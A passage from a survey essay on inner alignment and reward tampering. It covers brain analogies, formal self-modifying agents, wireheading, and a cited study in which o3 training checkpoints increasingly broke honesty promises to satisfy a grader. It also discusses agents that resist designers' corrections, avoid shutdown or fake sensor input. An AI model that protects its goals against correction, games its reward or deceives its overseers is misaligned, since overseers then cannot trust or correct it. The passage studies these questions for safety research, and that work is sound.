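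Dopamine may also inform the second learner directly. In earlier experiments, rats chose a lever less often if researchers blocked dopamine when the lever gave a reward, and more often if they triggered dopamine when it gave none. Wang and colleagues reproduced this in a network with frozen weights by altering the *δ* it received as an input. The difference between informing a learner and training it matters for whether the learner can get around the signal. A planner could learn to discount unreliable information, as Brand's patients did with the noisy glove, but it cannot discount a change to its own connections in the same way.

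These simulations reproduced the broad pattern of earlier findings but left out much of the brain's anatomy. Ryoma Hattori and colleagues (2023) tested the theory more directly in mice that had to keep track of which of two options was giving more reward. They blocked lasting changes to connections in the orbitofrontal cortex, part of the prefrontal cortex. This kept the mice from improving over many sessions, but those that were already experts could still adapt from one trial to the next. Silencing the region, however, did impair the experts. The theory predicts this pattern, although the experiment did not establish that dopamine does the training.

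### Rohin Shah's objection

In 2020 Adam Scholl summarised this work on an AI safety forum and presented it as a fairly clear example of a learned optimizer. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that the result followed from basic reinforcement learning theory. A bandit problem is partially observable because the player can't see the probabilities, so any good strategy must depend on past wins and losses. Successful training produces good strategies, so Shah argued that one should have expected, even before the experiment, that the network would adapt.

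Shah agreed that this was learning, but he complained that an unsurprising result was making readers more confident that trained systems would contain hidden optimizers. The tally in the bandit example is not an optimizer under Evan Hubinger and colleagues' definition, which requires a search through possible plans. Hubinger agreed that the result was not new evidence for learned optimizers, even though his 2019 paper had described such networks as the closest that existing research had come to producing them.

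Gwern added that researchers who study these networks think the networks approximate the full calculation of the odds rather than just repeating whatever won last. Experiments in *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?* (2021) support this, suggesting that a network's activity acts as an estimate of which task it is facing. Using such an estimate is more sophisticated than following a simple habit, but it isn't a search through plans.

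The best evidence of planning came from a task with two stages. Suppose the left button usually leads to room A and the right button to room B, but each occasionally leads to the other room. A player presses left, ends up in room B and finds a reward. A player who merely repeats successful actions will press left again, while one who understands the layout will press right. The frozen network behaved like the player who understands the layout, although its training method used no model of the task. Shah's point still applies, because a network could have learned the rule "switch after a surprising win" without modeling either room.

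Shah is right that behaviour alone can't settle whether the network plans, but this matters less for the brain, since people clearly make plans. A more important limitation here is that the network never had a goal that conflicted with its reward. It is an example of one learner producing another, but it provides little evidence about what happens when the two have conflicting goals.

### Why the planner and dopamine seldom come apart

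Scholl asked why, if the brain contains a learner trained by another learner, the two don't diverge disastrously more often. Scholl thought people functioned surprisingly well. Perhaps brains have some protective mechanism, or neither learner is powerful enough to do much damage. Scholl at first counted only deaths as disasters, but agreed with a commenter that it was better to count any case where a person's behaviour brings persistently low dopamine reward or where the cortex manipulates the dopamine system.

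Kaj Sotala, another writer on the forum, thought that the two learners work on similar enough timescales for one to correct the other. The planner develops because it is good at getting reward. If circumstances change and it gets less reward, dopamine gradually reshapes it. This might take days, whereas evolution takes many generations to correct a mismatch. Sotala expected milder failures, such as older people keeping habits that suit the society they grew up in, and thought that deeply established habits would take longer to change.

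Scholl replied that the planner might come to pursue its own stand-ins for reward. Sotala offered unusual sexual interests as a possible example, then noticed that they count against the argument, because they tend to appear early in life and persist.

The commenter who had redefined disaster gave a related answer, that the prefrontal cortex cannot separate itself from dopamine. If its plans keep leading to low reward, dopamine weakens whatever produced them. The formula for *δ* shows why the prefrontal cortex could not easily escape this by deceiving itself. The planner helps to supply *V*, so it could convince itself that a reward of 10 was coming and immediately get a *δ* of 10, but when nothing arrived, a *δ* of −10 would cancel it out. Over a whole episode, the signals add up to the reward received minus the reward expected at the start, so a false expectation along the way adds nothing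 to the total as long as the planner does not control *r*.

This kind of correction only works on things the learner tries. Suppose a monk expects a reward of 0 from a good dinner that would really bring 10, and each dinner closes a tenth of the gap. After seven dinners his estimate is above 5, but if he never eats one it stays at 0. The same commenter gave the example of an ascetic whose companions approve of resisting temptation. Giving in feels bad and holding out earns praise, so the ascetic may never discover the alternative. Religious groups often keep well away from temptations, which the commenter thought could have this effect. A determined person might manage the same thing alone.

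Byrnes, who also took part in the discussion, imagined a hermit writing a book. The hermit's love of clever phrases might have begun as a way to impress people. A writer with readers would lose interest in such phrases if they never impressed anyone, but the hermit might polish them for years. Byrnes thinks that nearly all thoughts depend on learned predictions of reward and that only a tiny fraction get checked against an innate signal. If so, a planner can drift far from what the signal rewards without tampering with it.

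Scholl suspected that a more powerful planner could more easily escape the influence of the dopamine system that trains it. It might hide its activity from that system, or send it whatever triggers reward, regardless of what the planner was pursuing. A commenter on *Inner alignment in the brain*, a 2020 essay by Byrnes, raised the same worry. Byrnes agreed that, without careful design, a cortex-like AI would eventually become clever enough to undermine the part that steers it, locking in the values it had at that point. The appetite-reducing medicines in the previous section offer some support for this.

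A few commenters doubted that a split would look disastrous. People with almost any goals need money, health and allies, so a planner that had abandoned its original signals might still lead an ordinary life. One commenter compared this to Russia, which went through a revolution, a civil war and purges but still looked to other countries like a state trying to expand its influence and resist invasion. If they are right, we can't infer much from the shortage of disasters about how often planners and their signals diverge.

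### Anorexia as a possible exception

Scholl's most plausible example of a disastrous split was anorexia nervosa, an illness in which people eat too little to maintain a safe weight and often have an intense fear of gaining weight. Scholl tentatively suggested that something in the brain starts to pursue thinness and becomes strong enough to crowd out almost every other goal. Food can even become repulsive to people who are dying and don't want to die, as if the cortex had altered the reward signal.

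Another commenter objected that people with anorexia rarely starve to death, and that many instead kill themselves, which doesn't obviously follow from wanting to be thin and is also common in schizophrenia. The commenter would accept lasting damage from starvation as an example, but thought that was a weaker claim. Jon Arcelus and colleagues (2011) pooled 36 studies and found about five deaths a year per 1,000 people with anorexia, nearly six times the expected rate. About one in five of those who died had killed themselves, so suicide doesn't explain most of the deaths, although the figures don't establish that starvation caused the rest.

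Brain scans suggest that habit plays a part in anorexia. Karin Foerde and colleagues (2015) scanned 21 people with anorexia and 21 without it as they chose between foods. The patients relied more on the dorsal striatum, a region involved in habits, and activity linking it to the prefrontal cortex was related to how much they ate the next day. One theory is that dieting begins because it is rewarding, for example by earning compliments, and becomes automatic with repetition. If so, hunger fails to correct the behavior, but this failure doesn't require clever planning to resist hunger.

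A study by Guido Frank and colleagues (2021) is closer to Scholl's idea. They scanned the brains of 197 women with various eating disorders and 120 without as the women unexpectedly received or missed out on a sweet drink. Among the women with eating disorders, those with a lower body mass index had stronger brain responses to the surprise. In this group, the ventral striatum, part of the reward system, also appeared to influence the hypothalamus, which helps regulate hunger. In the other women, the influence appeared to run the opposite way. Learned responses might therefore be overriding hunger in women with eating disorders, but scans can only estimate the direction of influence, and months of undereating could have caused the difference.

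Rats can develop something similar without any idea of thinness. If they have a running wheel but can get food for only about an hour a day, many run more and more, eat too little and starve unless someone intervenes. Rats on the same feeding schedule without a wheel usually adapt. Genes also seem to matter in people. Hunna Watson and colleagues (2019) compared about 17,000 people with anorexia to 55,000 without it and found genetic links to metabolism as well as to psychiatric conditions. Some patients may therefore have had unusual hunger signals before they started dieting.

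Many people recover, but often slowly. In an American study by Kamryn Eddy and colleagues (2017), about 31 per cent of the women with anorexia had recovered after nine years and 63 per cent after 22. If dopamine corrects such patterns within days, as Sotala proposed, something must be preventing it in anorexia. Anorexia is good evidence that learned behaviour can withstand a basic drive for years, but it is unknown whether the cortex has taken control of the reward signal.

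### Signals that respond to thoughts

Byrnes thinks dopamine responds to plans as well as to results, which could make it more effective at restraining a planner. In his model, the cortex produces a thought, such as a memory, an idea or a plan. Small predictors, trained over the person's life, then signal to the hypothalamus and brainstem whether the thought will lead to, for example, pain or a sweet taste. Those older regions make the thought more or less appealing, and an unappealing thought gives way to another.

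Byrnes's usual example is a spider. A primitive visual system in the midbrain detects a dark, scuttling shape and makes the person flinch. The cortex separately recognises a spider and learns that the two go together, so later just thinking about a spider can make the heart race. Byrnes admits he has no good evidence for this particular example. In one study, researchers showed pictures of spiders to a person who had intact midbrain vision but no visual cortex, and the person did not react. He suspects the spider has to move, but bases this partly on introspection.

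If the model is right, planning to get around a signal can feel bad. Suppose a father considers taking a pill so that he can abandon his children without feeling guilty. The pill would work only after he takes it, so he can still feel guilty while considering the plan. In the toy calculation from the first section, this guilt is a penalty on the plan to disable the signal.

But how much a plan hurts depends on how the person thinks about it. Byrnes notes that "I'm going to the gym" and "I'm going to the gym to get fit" may describe the same trip but differ in appeal. The father might think only about how badly he needs a rest from feeling guilty, and not about his children. People can also influence these predictors indirectly. Byrnes once failed to hold back tears in front of an angry boss, but says he can make himself cry by imagining kittens shivering in the rain. He thinks the planner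 and the predictors work partly against each other, because the planner searches for thoughts that score well and may find ones that score better than they should. An AI might be able to edit its predictors directly.

The predictors also sometimes learn the wrong associations. Byrnes proposes that whatever a person is thinking about when a signal arrives gets the credit or blame. If someone punches him in the back while he is thinking about a television programme, his attention has to move to the pain before the learning happens, or he will associate the programme with being hit. Evolution seems to have limited such mistakes. Rats easily learn to freeze at a sound that comes before a shock and to feel sick at a taste that comes before vomiting, but they struggle to learn to freeze at a taste or feel sick at a sound. This suggests that each predictor receives only some kinds of information,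 which would also give a planner ways to hide information from it.

### Why the planner need not pursue reward

A low estimate of a drug's value can keep someone from ever trying it. In Byrnes's model, this happens even if the planner knows the estimate is wrong. Byrnes knows that cocaine would produce intense feelings, but imagining taking it leaves him mostly indifferent, because reading about the drug has barely changed his predictors. The next section describes a formal counterpart, the observation-utility agent, which judges possible futures by its present standards.

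Byrnes expects a brain-like agent to have some interest in reward for its own sake. Most people would like to feel better, other things being equal, but few would give up everything else for it. An agent would sacrifice anything for reward only if it had learned to value nothing else. A weak desire for reward is harder to prevent, because an agent that understands itself will have a concept of feeling good and will probably learn to like it.

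The argument depends on how much predictors learn from secondhand descriptions. A good restaurant review can make someone hungry for a dish they have never tried, so descriptions must have some effect. A planner that understood its own predictors well might make itself want a reward by imagining it. But a weaker form of Byrnes's point still holds, because knowing that something would be rewarding is not the same as wanting it.

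Designers still face the dilemma from the first section, that correcting the predictors too much or too little is dangerous. According to *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, the main risk of too much correction is that the agent exploits flaws in the reward. With too little, the agent's desires may depend on accidents of its early experience, or extend in unexpected ways as its understanding of the world changes. Byrnes sees no obvious way to avoid both kinds of risk.

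### Evidence for a learner and a steering system

In *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, Chen and Macosko (2026) make the most detailed recent case for Byrnes's division of the brain into two parts. Using detailed maps of the mouse brain, they argue that the cortex, striatum and cerebellum expand mainly by adding copies of similar units, much as engineers enlarge an AI model by adding parameters, while the hypothalamus and brainstem expand mainly by adding new cell types.

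Experiments support part of this. In rodents, stimulating small groups of neurons has produced thirst, itching, nausea or a craving for air. In people, stimulating the midbrain or hypothalamus has occasionally caused sudden despair or shame. So these regions can produce specific and sometimes complex feelings. Chen and Macosko also note that hundreds of the cell populations they describe have receptors for GLP-1, the hormone that semaglutide imitates, as do parts of the learning system. This may help explain why the drug affects drinking as well as eating.

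But the paper credits Byrnes with inspiring the idea and helping with the writing, so it is not independent support for him. Its main example of complicated innate machinery is swallowing, which coordinates dozens of muscles with breathing but need not involve training a learner. The first section's doubt about the cell types therefore still applies. The steering system is also less fixed than code, since puberty, body fat and social dominance can change the strength of its drives.

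Byrnes has also moved the boundary between the two parts. He originally contrasted the neocortex with everything beneath it. A year later he was inclined to put almost everything except the hypothalamus and brainstem in the learning part, including the amygdala, which many people think of as the brain's fear centre. He also withdrew two successive explanations of how the cortex learns to trigger bodily reactions. So many changes suggest that the general idea is better supported than any particular account of the wiring.

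The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett would probably disagree more fundamentally. She argues that "anger" and "fear" are learned categories that group together quite different bodily states. Byrnes accepts this about the emotions people have names for, but he thinks there are innate reactions beneath them, and he isn't sure whether Barrett thinks those reactions exist. If they don't, the learner partly constructs its own fear, and someone who comes to see spiders differently is changing the emotion itself rather than escaping a fixed signal.

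## Formal agents that can rewrite their own goals

In people, it is often unclear where the learner ends and the signals that steer it begin. Some AI researchers have avoided this difficulty by studying idealised agents. They write the agent's goal as a formula, assume the agent plans perfectly, and ask what it would do if it could edit the formula. No existing system works like this, but the exercise shows which assumptions lead an agent to protect a signal and which lead it to remove the signal or take control of it.

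### Judging a new goal by the old one

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that almost all capable AI systems would protect their goals from modification. His later *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives the example of a chess-playing robot that would resist being made to value checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. The robot would resist even without any special attachment to its goal, because it predicts what would happen after the change and judges that outcome only by its value for chess.

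*Reflectively consistent degree of freedom* (Yudkowsky, 2016) makes the same point with the example of Gandhi, who does not want to kill anyone. Someone offers him a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses because he foresees that he would then kill, and he judges that outcome by his current values.

An agent is reflectively stable in some respect if, when it can rewrite itself or build a successor, it will choose only designs that resemble it in that respect. *Reflective stability* uses the example of a satisficer, an agent that looks for any option that is good enough, to show why a stable agent must also reject designs that differ. Suppose the satisficer's goal is to have at least 100 paperclips. It would approve a successor with the same goal, but it would also approve one that makes as many paperclips as possible, since that one will make 100 too. A single rewrite could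 therefore turn the satisficer into a maximizer, and nothing in the agent would oppose the change.

Reflective stability does not make a goal good. Yudkowsky argues that many different goals are reflectively stable. A murderer who wanted to go on killing would refuse a pill that made him peaceful, for the same reason that Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill. If the argument is right, designers who give an agent the wrong goal can't expect it to correct the mistake by thinking harder.

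### Three ways to value a rewrite

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned Omohundro's argument into a theorem and found that whether it holds depends on how the agent calculates. At each step, their agent takes an ordinary action, such as a chess move, and chooses the utility function it will have at the next step. A utility function gives every possible history of actions and observations a score between 0 and 1. An agent that wants to keep its current goals chooses the function it already has.

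The agent picks the action with the highest estimated value. In the formulas below, *h*′ is the history after the next step, E is the average over the outcomes the agent considers possible, and *γ* is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later utility count for less. The agent's present utility function is *u*ₜ, and *u*ₜ₊₁ is the one the action installs. The agent's present policy, or rule for choosing actions, is *π*, and *π*ₜ₊₁ is the one it would follow after the rewrite.

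| Agent | Estimated value of an action |
|---|---|
| Hedonistic | E[*u*ₜ₊₁(*h*′) + *γV*(*h*′, *π*)] |
| Ignorant | E[*u*ₜ(*h*′) + *γV*ₜ(*h*′, *π*)] |
| Realistic | E[*u*ₜ(*h*′) + *γV*ₜ(*h*′, *π*ₜ₊₁)] |

*V* is the value of everything after the next step, which each agent calculates by the same method. A hedonistic agent scores each future moment with the utility function it will have then. An ignorant agent uses its current utility function throughout, but assumes that it will keep following its current policy even if it modifies itself. A realistic agent also uses its current utility function throughout, but correctly predicts that a rewrite will change how it behaves.

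Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. Because of a bug, the agent can type a certain command to change its own utility function to one that always returns 1. The hedonistic agent types the command. They prove that always typing it achieves the highest possible total utility, 1/(1 − *γ*), which is 10 if the discount factor *γ* is 0.9, however badly the agent plays chess. In the worst case, the agent then cares only about surviving to keep receiving its perfect score, and may be hard to stop. It might instead not care whether anyone shuts it down.

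The ignorant agent is indifferent to the command because it expects to keep playing chess as before. It may therefore rewrite or damage itself by accident. The realistic agent does not use the command, because it predicts that a future self satisfied with everything would win fewer games.

### Two games of chess

In a small example with invented numbers, the three agents face the same situation but choose differently. A robot has time for two games and starts with a utility function that gives 1 for a chess win and 0 for anything else. It can change its goal only during the first game, when it has three options.

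- It can play on with the same goal, which gives it a 0.6 chance of winning each game.
- It can type the command that makes everything worth 1. This forfeits the first game, and afterwards the robot plays carelessly and loses the second.
- It can install a program that raises its chance of winning the first game to 0.7. The program also replaces its goal with one that gives 1 for each game of checkers and 0 for chess, so it will spend the second period playing checkers.

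With no discounting, the robot's estimates are as follows.

| Option | Hedonistic | Ignorant | Realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play on | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 |
| Make everything worth 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 + 0.6 = 0.6 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Install the program | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0.7 + 0.6 = 1.3 | 0.7 + 0 = 0.7 |

The hedonistic robot types the command, loses both games and rates the result as perfect. The ignorant robot installs the program expecting 1.3 wins, but averages only 0.7 because it did not foresee losing interest in chess. The realistic robot keeps playing. In the full model, an agent can combine any move with any rewrite, so an ignorant agent never has a positive reason to change its goal. In this example, it does so only because the change comes with a stronger first game.

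### The theorem and what it assumes

The main theorem is that if an agent's first policy is optimal by the realistic formula, then however the agent rewrites itself, each later action will be as good, by its original utility function, as the one its first policy would have chosen. The proof works one step at a time. If a new policy would act worse after even one possible observation, installing it would lower the estimated value of the present action, so an optimal agent would not install it. The agent may still rewrite itself to compute faster, because that does not make its actions worse.

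Everitt and colleagues say it is almost a tautology that realistic agents perform well, since the realistic formula is what the agent should expect to achieve by its original standard. Their result improves on an earlier one by Bill Hibbard, who showed only that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself. The ignorant agent also has such a policy, but it may follow a different optimal policy and ruin itself.

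The theorem is most useful for its assumptions. The agent has to plan optimally, know which of its actions will change it, and judge every future by its current utility function, which can't depend on the rewrites themselves. It also has to believe that its rewrites will affect its surroundings only through its later actions. The model leaves out the possibility of someone else changing the agent.

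### A signal as a value, a cost or a goal

The theorem is about goals, so what it implies about pain or guilt depends on how those signals relate to the agent's goals. For example, a delivery robot might have an alarm that sounds whenever it comes within a metre of a pedestrian.

If the robot itself wants to stay a metre away from people, it has good reason to keep the alarm. It will judge a plan to disconnect the alarm by how many people it would then come within a metre of. But it values the alarm only as a way to keep its distance, so it might replace the alarm with a better sensor.

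Suppose the robot cares only about delivering parcels, and the alarm cuts its power for a minute whenever it goes off. The alarm is then an obstacle, like the coil under Charles's armpit, and the robot will remove it if it expects to deliver more parcels by doing so. The theorem does not rule this out, because cutting the wire doesn't change the robot's utility function.

If a designer has instead told the robot to keep the alarm silent, cutting the wire achieves the goal completely. A chess robot could do something similar. Omohundro (2009) points out in *AGI-08 Talk* that it would have an internal register recording how many games it has won. A robot whose goal is to make that number as large as possible can simply increase it, but doing so gains nothing for a robot whose goal is to win games.

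Realistic agents can still take control of a reward signal. Everitt and colleagues note that their chess agent, whose goal is reward, might alter the chessboard program so that it gives reward without a win. The agent would keep its goal and change only the reward it receives. They use the word "wireheading" only for this kind of interference and treat it as a different problem from rewriting a goal.

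Designers might try to prevent rewrites with another signal. In the talk, Omohundro considers an agent that feels something like nausea whenever it thinks about changing its own code. He expects a capable agent to treat this as one more problem to solve. It could build other agents to make the change, or write a new layer of software on top of the old one and edit only the new layer. The nausea would only be an obstacle, like the alarm that cuts the power. Everitt and colleagues add that a realistic agent needs no such punishment, and that the punishment could discourage useful changes, such as making the code faster.

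Signals that teach are more vulnerable to resistance than signals that punish. When a new food tastes delicious, the pleasure changes what a person wants, which in the model amounts to an outside rewrite of the agent's goals. A realistic agent would resist it for the same reason that Gandhi refuses the pill. Everitt and colleagues list three consequences. If designers find a mistake in the original utility function, the agent will resist their attempt to correct it. If the agent's utility function is supposed to change as it learns, it will want to make itself stop learning. And if its designers made it try unfamiliar actions now and then, it may remove that habit, because exploring usually gives worse results in the short run. The steered optimizer that Byrnes describes relies on having its goals changed throughout its life, so a realistic agent would be very hard to steer in this way.

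### Observation-utility agents

Daniel Dewey proposed observation-utility agents in 2011 as an alternative to agents that seek reward. To evaluate a plan, a reward-seeking agent predicts what number its reward program will produce if it carries out the plan. An observation-utility agent predicts what will happen in the world and then applies its current reward program to that prediction.

Suppose a day's work would earn a reward of 7, and a hacked program would give 100 for doing nothing. The reward-seeking agent hacks the program to get the larger reward. The observation-utility agent judges both options by its present program, which would give 0 for a day without work, so it does the work. It may fully understand the hack, but it has no reason to use it. This design is an attempt to make the signal part of what the agent values, as with the robot that wants to keep its distance from people.

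In their 2021 paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues call the same approach "current-RF optimization", where RF stands for reward function. They say it solves only one of two problems, because an agent can also tamper with the information that the reward function receives. The delivery robot might keep the rule about a metre's distance but put a photograph of an empty street in front of its camera. Preventing this requires the agent's utility to depend on where the pedestrians are, not on what the camera shows.

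*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a companion to the 2016 paper by Everitt and Marcus Hutter, says the main drawback of agents with goals about the state of the world is that someone has to write their utility function. It proposes an agent that tries to maximise a true utility function it does not know, and treats reward as evidence about that function. Such an agent should have less reason to fake a reward, because false evidence would not change the true function. It would also have a reason to keep a genuine signal while it could still learn from it.

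The difficulty is then to determine what the reward is evidence about. In a comment on Byrnes's essay about steered optimizers, Thomas Kwa points out that a goal that refers to something outside the agent could refer to several different things. A system that people trained might aim at what its training process rewards, at what the people want, or even at whatever evolution favoured in them. An agent that aims at what people want could also find it easier to change the people, for example by giving them a drug that makes them content with very little. Its utility function would count that as a success.

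### When the world responds to a rewrite

Some agents would accept a new goal because of how others would respond to it. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with the example of an agent that adds a desire for revenge to its utility function and reveals that desire to deter attackers. Robert Frank's briefcase owner, whose anger protects him from thieves, would have the same reason to make himself prone to anger if he weren't already.

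Suppose the owner cares only about money and would otherwise certainly lose his $200 briefcase. If he makes himself angry enough to sue, and the thief can see this, the thief will probably leave him alone. If the thief steals the briefcase anyway, the owner sues and gets it back but loses $300 in earnings. If *p* is the chance of a theft despite his anger, he expects to lose 300*p* dollars instead of 200, so he should make himself angry if *p* is less than two-thirds. He bases this decision entirely on his present goal, but carrying it out gives him a different goal.

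The example drops the assumption that the agent's surroundings do not respond to its rewrites, because the thief reacts to the owner's goals before the owner acts. *Rational agents have universal drives* gives similar examples. A system running out of money might accept payment to promote a company's products, and a defeated military system might accept a partial change to its goals to avoid destruction. In the talk, Omohundro also mentions an agent that saves storage space by deleting parts of its utility function it never expects to use, and one whose strange goal is to have a utility function of zero.

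All these agents still judge a rewrite by their current goals, so Gandhi's reasoning still applies, but it doesn't guarantee that goals stay the same. The bargains may be the most useful exceptions for a designer, since they suggest that an agent might tolerate a steering signal if it expected worse treatment without one. But once the threat had gone, the agent would have no reason to keep its side of the bargain unless the change had altered what it wanted.

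### Agents without a single utility function

The theorem also assumes that an agent has one utility function to protect. Bales's *Will AI Avoid Exploitation* sets out a popular argument for expecting this of advanced AI: other agents can use a series of trades to exploit anyone who does not maximise expected utility, leaving them with a certain loss. Omohundro gives the example of someone who prefers being in Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. If each move seems worth a $100 fare, three flights return this traveller to the starting city $300 poorer.

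Omohundro admits that competition removes only weaknesses that someone is currently exploiting. He expects a self-improving AI to look for all its possible weaknesses, if the search doesn't take too many resources. But the traveller could also avoid the loss by remembering the earlier flights and refusing to buy the third ticket. An agent that follows such a rule avoids this trap even though its preferences are still circular, so avoiding exploitation may not require a single consistent goal.

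Everitt and colleagues point out that, when an agent cannot modify itself, any policy is optimal for some utility function, such as one that assigns maximum utility whenever the agent does what the policy says. Describing a system as a utility maximiser is therefore not enough to predict that it will protect its goals. A toy car that drives in circles maximises the utility of driving in circles, but nobody would expect it to resist a change to its steering. To predict that a system will protect its goals, one has to show that it uses them to judge plans, including plans to change itself.

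An agent without a single utility function may resist a change in one situation and welcome it in another. Schelling's boy did this with his blanket, depending on whether he was warm or freezing. The theorem doesn't clearly apply to him unless one decides which of his utility functions is the current one. A trained AI that behaved differently in different settings would be no easier to predict.

### Whether trained agents aim at reward

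Everitt and colleagues warn that agents built to optimise utility moment by moment, as in reinforcement learning, have an incentive to modify themselves. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner disputes the premise that a trained agent's goal is its reward. Everitt and colleagues' formulas describe agents that choose whatever scores highest. In practice, developers use reward to adjust a network, which may end up with a different goal.

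Training selects agents that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that it selects just as strongly for whatever always goes with reward. If the robot gets reward exactly when rubbish goes into the bin, training favours a desire for tidy rooms as much as a desire for reward. Turner also asks why a robot at the start of its training would have thoughts about reward for training to strengthen, any more than thoughts about the blue walls of the training room.

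Turner's robot is a realistic agent, because it uses its current interest in rubbish to judge what the button would do to it. So Turner relies on the premise that leads to goal protection, while disputing the one that leads to capture.

In 2025 Turner withdrew the argument about early thoughts as it applied to language models. These models are trained on text about reward, and about AIs that seek it, before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning can strengthen existing ideas about reward. Turner now considers reward-seeking agents more likely than in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary training alone will not produce one. To meet Turner's strict test, a system would have to choose reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without reward more than 70 per cent of the time, and also try to influence the reward signal itself.

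Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested a weaker kind of reward-seeking, which they define as acting on beliefs about what the grader (the automated process that scores a model's output) rewards. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, used saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that aimed only at capability and included no safety training. They trained copies of each version on invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that preferred honesty, and the other set swapped these preferences.

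They then gave the copies coding tasks that a model could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

| Share of promises broken | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty | 24% | 9% |
| Difference | 16 points | 78 points |

The late version mostly did what it believed the grader wanted, even when it acknowledged the conflict in its written reasoning. Across 14 other coding tests, models also sided with the grader more as training went on. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and developers, the models' preferences changed comparatively little, so the later models probably had not just become more responsive to everything they read.

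This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model care what its grader thinks, and it weakens any claim that trained systems ignore reward. But Højmark and colleagues say their measure cannot distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect another goal, for instance by avoiding modification. The first kind would have a reason to take control of the signal. The second, like Hubinger and colleagues' hypothetical agent on the grid, would stop caring about the grader once the grader could no longer modify it. None of these tests let the models alter the reward signal, so they don't refute Turner's stricter prediction.

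### People who let some goals change

People fit the realistic formula in some cases but not in others. Byrnes vows to keep caring about the world, by altering the brain if necessary, as a realistic agent would if a steering signal threatened its goal. But the thought of no longer enjoying chocolate doesn't trouble Byrnes, though it would trouble an agent whose utility function counted bars of chocolate.

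One possible explanation, which keeps the theory intact, is that Byrnes wanted enjoyment all along and chocolate was only a means to it. Someone who wants only enjoyment should be willing to swap a love of chocolate for an equally strong love of liquorice. But most parents would refuse to swap their love for their own child for an equally strong love of someone else's, so not every attachment is a means to a feeling. The other explanation is that people have no single utility function but many goals, which they protect to different degrees, in which case the theorem applies to the vow but not to the whole person.

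In the same exchange, Pongo rejects a different premise, that an agent already knows what it values. If the endless cake felt empty, Pongo would trust that experience over any earlier guess about what would be good, and would change the goal.

*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) notes that standard decision theory shows why information about the world is valuable but treats an agent's values as settled. The paper proves that, under broad conditions, an agent can expect to gain by refining its values before it acts.

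Pongo's cake shows how such a gain can arise. Suppose an ordinary dinner is worth 6 to Pongo, and the cake is equally likely to be worth 10 or nothing. Without a taste, Pongo should choose the dinner, because the cake is worth only 5 on average. If a taste would reveal the cake's value, Pongo could eat the cake when it felt fulfilling and switch to the dinner when the cake felt empty, for an average of 8. The feeling of emptiness therefore raises Pongo's average by 2, and Pongo would be foolish to remove it.

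The tiny robots that Byrnes imagined replace emptiness with fulfilment, so the cake would feel like a 10 every time. Pongo would learn nothing from the feeling and would always choose the cake, so its average value would fall back to 5, less than the dinner's. Pongo's refusal to eat such a cake therefore makes sense for someone who treats the feeling as evidence of the cake's value. A hedonistic agent would accept the robots, because it would count the cake as worth 10 however Pongo would have felt without them.

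This attitude is compatible with the theorem, because a utility function can depend on later experiences. One could describe Pongo as having a fixed goal of getting whatever those experiences turn out to favour when left undisturbed. Such an agent would let its signals revise its particular goals, but it would resist tampering with the signals, whether by others or by itself. "Undisturbed" is hard to define, though. Pongo would rule out the tiny robots, but semaglutide also changes how food feels, and many people who take it believe it brings them closer to what they really want.

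Byrnes suggested that designers could perhaps steer an agent into a state in which it happily accepts steering signals. They would have to do this while the signals could still change the agent's goals, because an agent that already treated its present goals as final would resist the attempt as it would any other change to them.

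## Reinforcement learners that can produce their own reward

The formal agents in the previous section foresee everything a rewrite would do. A real reinforcement learner usually starts by acting almost at random, and an algorithm makes the actions that led to reward more likely. Two recent experiments gave such learners an easy way to produce their own reward. The learners did much worse on the intended task in both, but neither experiment required them to understand the signal.

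### Needs that the agent can reset

Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested a reward loosely modelled on bodily drives such as hunger. The agent moves around a small grid of rooms and has three needs: to see new views, to pick something up and to open a door. Each need is a number between 0 and 1 that starts at 0.5 and grows slightly at every step. A new view lowers the first need by 0.1, while picking up an object or opening a door empties the matching need. The agent's total drive is

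*D* = *h*₁² + *h*₂² + *h*₃²

where the *h*s are the three needs. Its reward at each step is the amount by which *D* falls, or a penalty if *D* rises.

This reward is bounded. *D* starts at 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 and can't go below 0, so an agent can gain at most 0.75 from relief in an episode. Letting a need grow and then relieving it only regains the reward lost while the need was growing. Some researchers have proposed bounded rewards as a safer target for AI, because they give an agent less reason to do anything extreme.

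The agents also got a reward of up to 1 for completing a task, with more for finishing sooner. In DoorKey they had 640 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. In KeyCorridor they had 270 steps to find a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball. Metoyer trained them with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard method. It lets an agent act for a while, then makes actions that turned out better than expected slightly more likely and the others slightly less likely. Each agent trained for two million steps.

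One of the agent's seven actions normally does nothing. In some runs, Metoyer turned it into a button that reset all three needs to zero. An agent counted as solving the task if it succeeded in at least 90 per cent of episodes near the end of training. Some runs used normalisation, which rescales, within each batch, PPO's scores for how much better or worse than expected each action turned out.

| Task and settings | Solved with the button | Solved without it |
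|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, slow-growing needs, normalised | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey, slow-growing needs, not normalised | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey, fast-growing needs, normalised | 1 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| DoorKey, fast-growing needs, not normalised | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor, slow-growing needs, normalised | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

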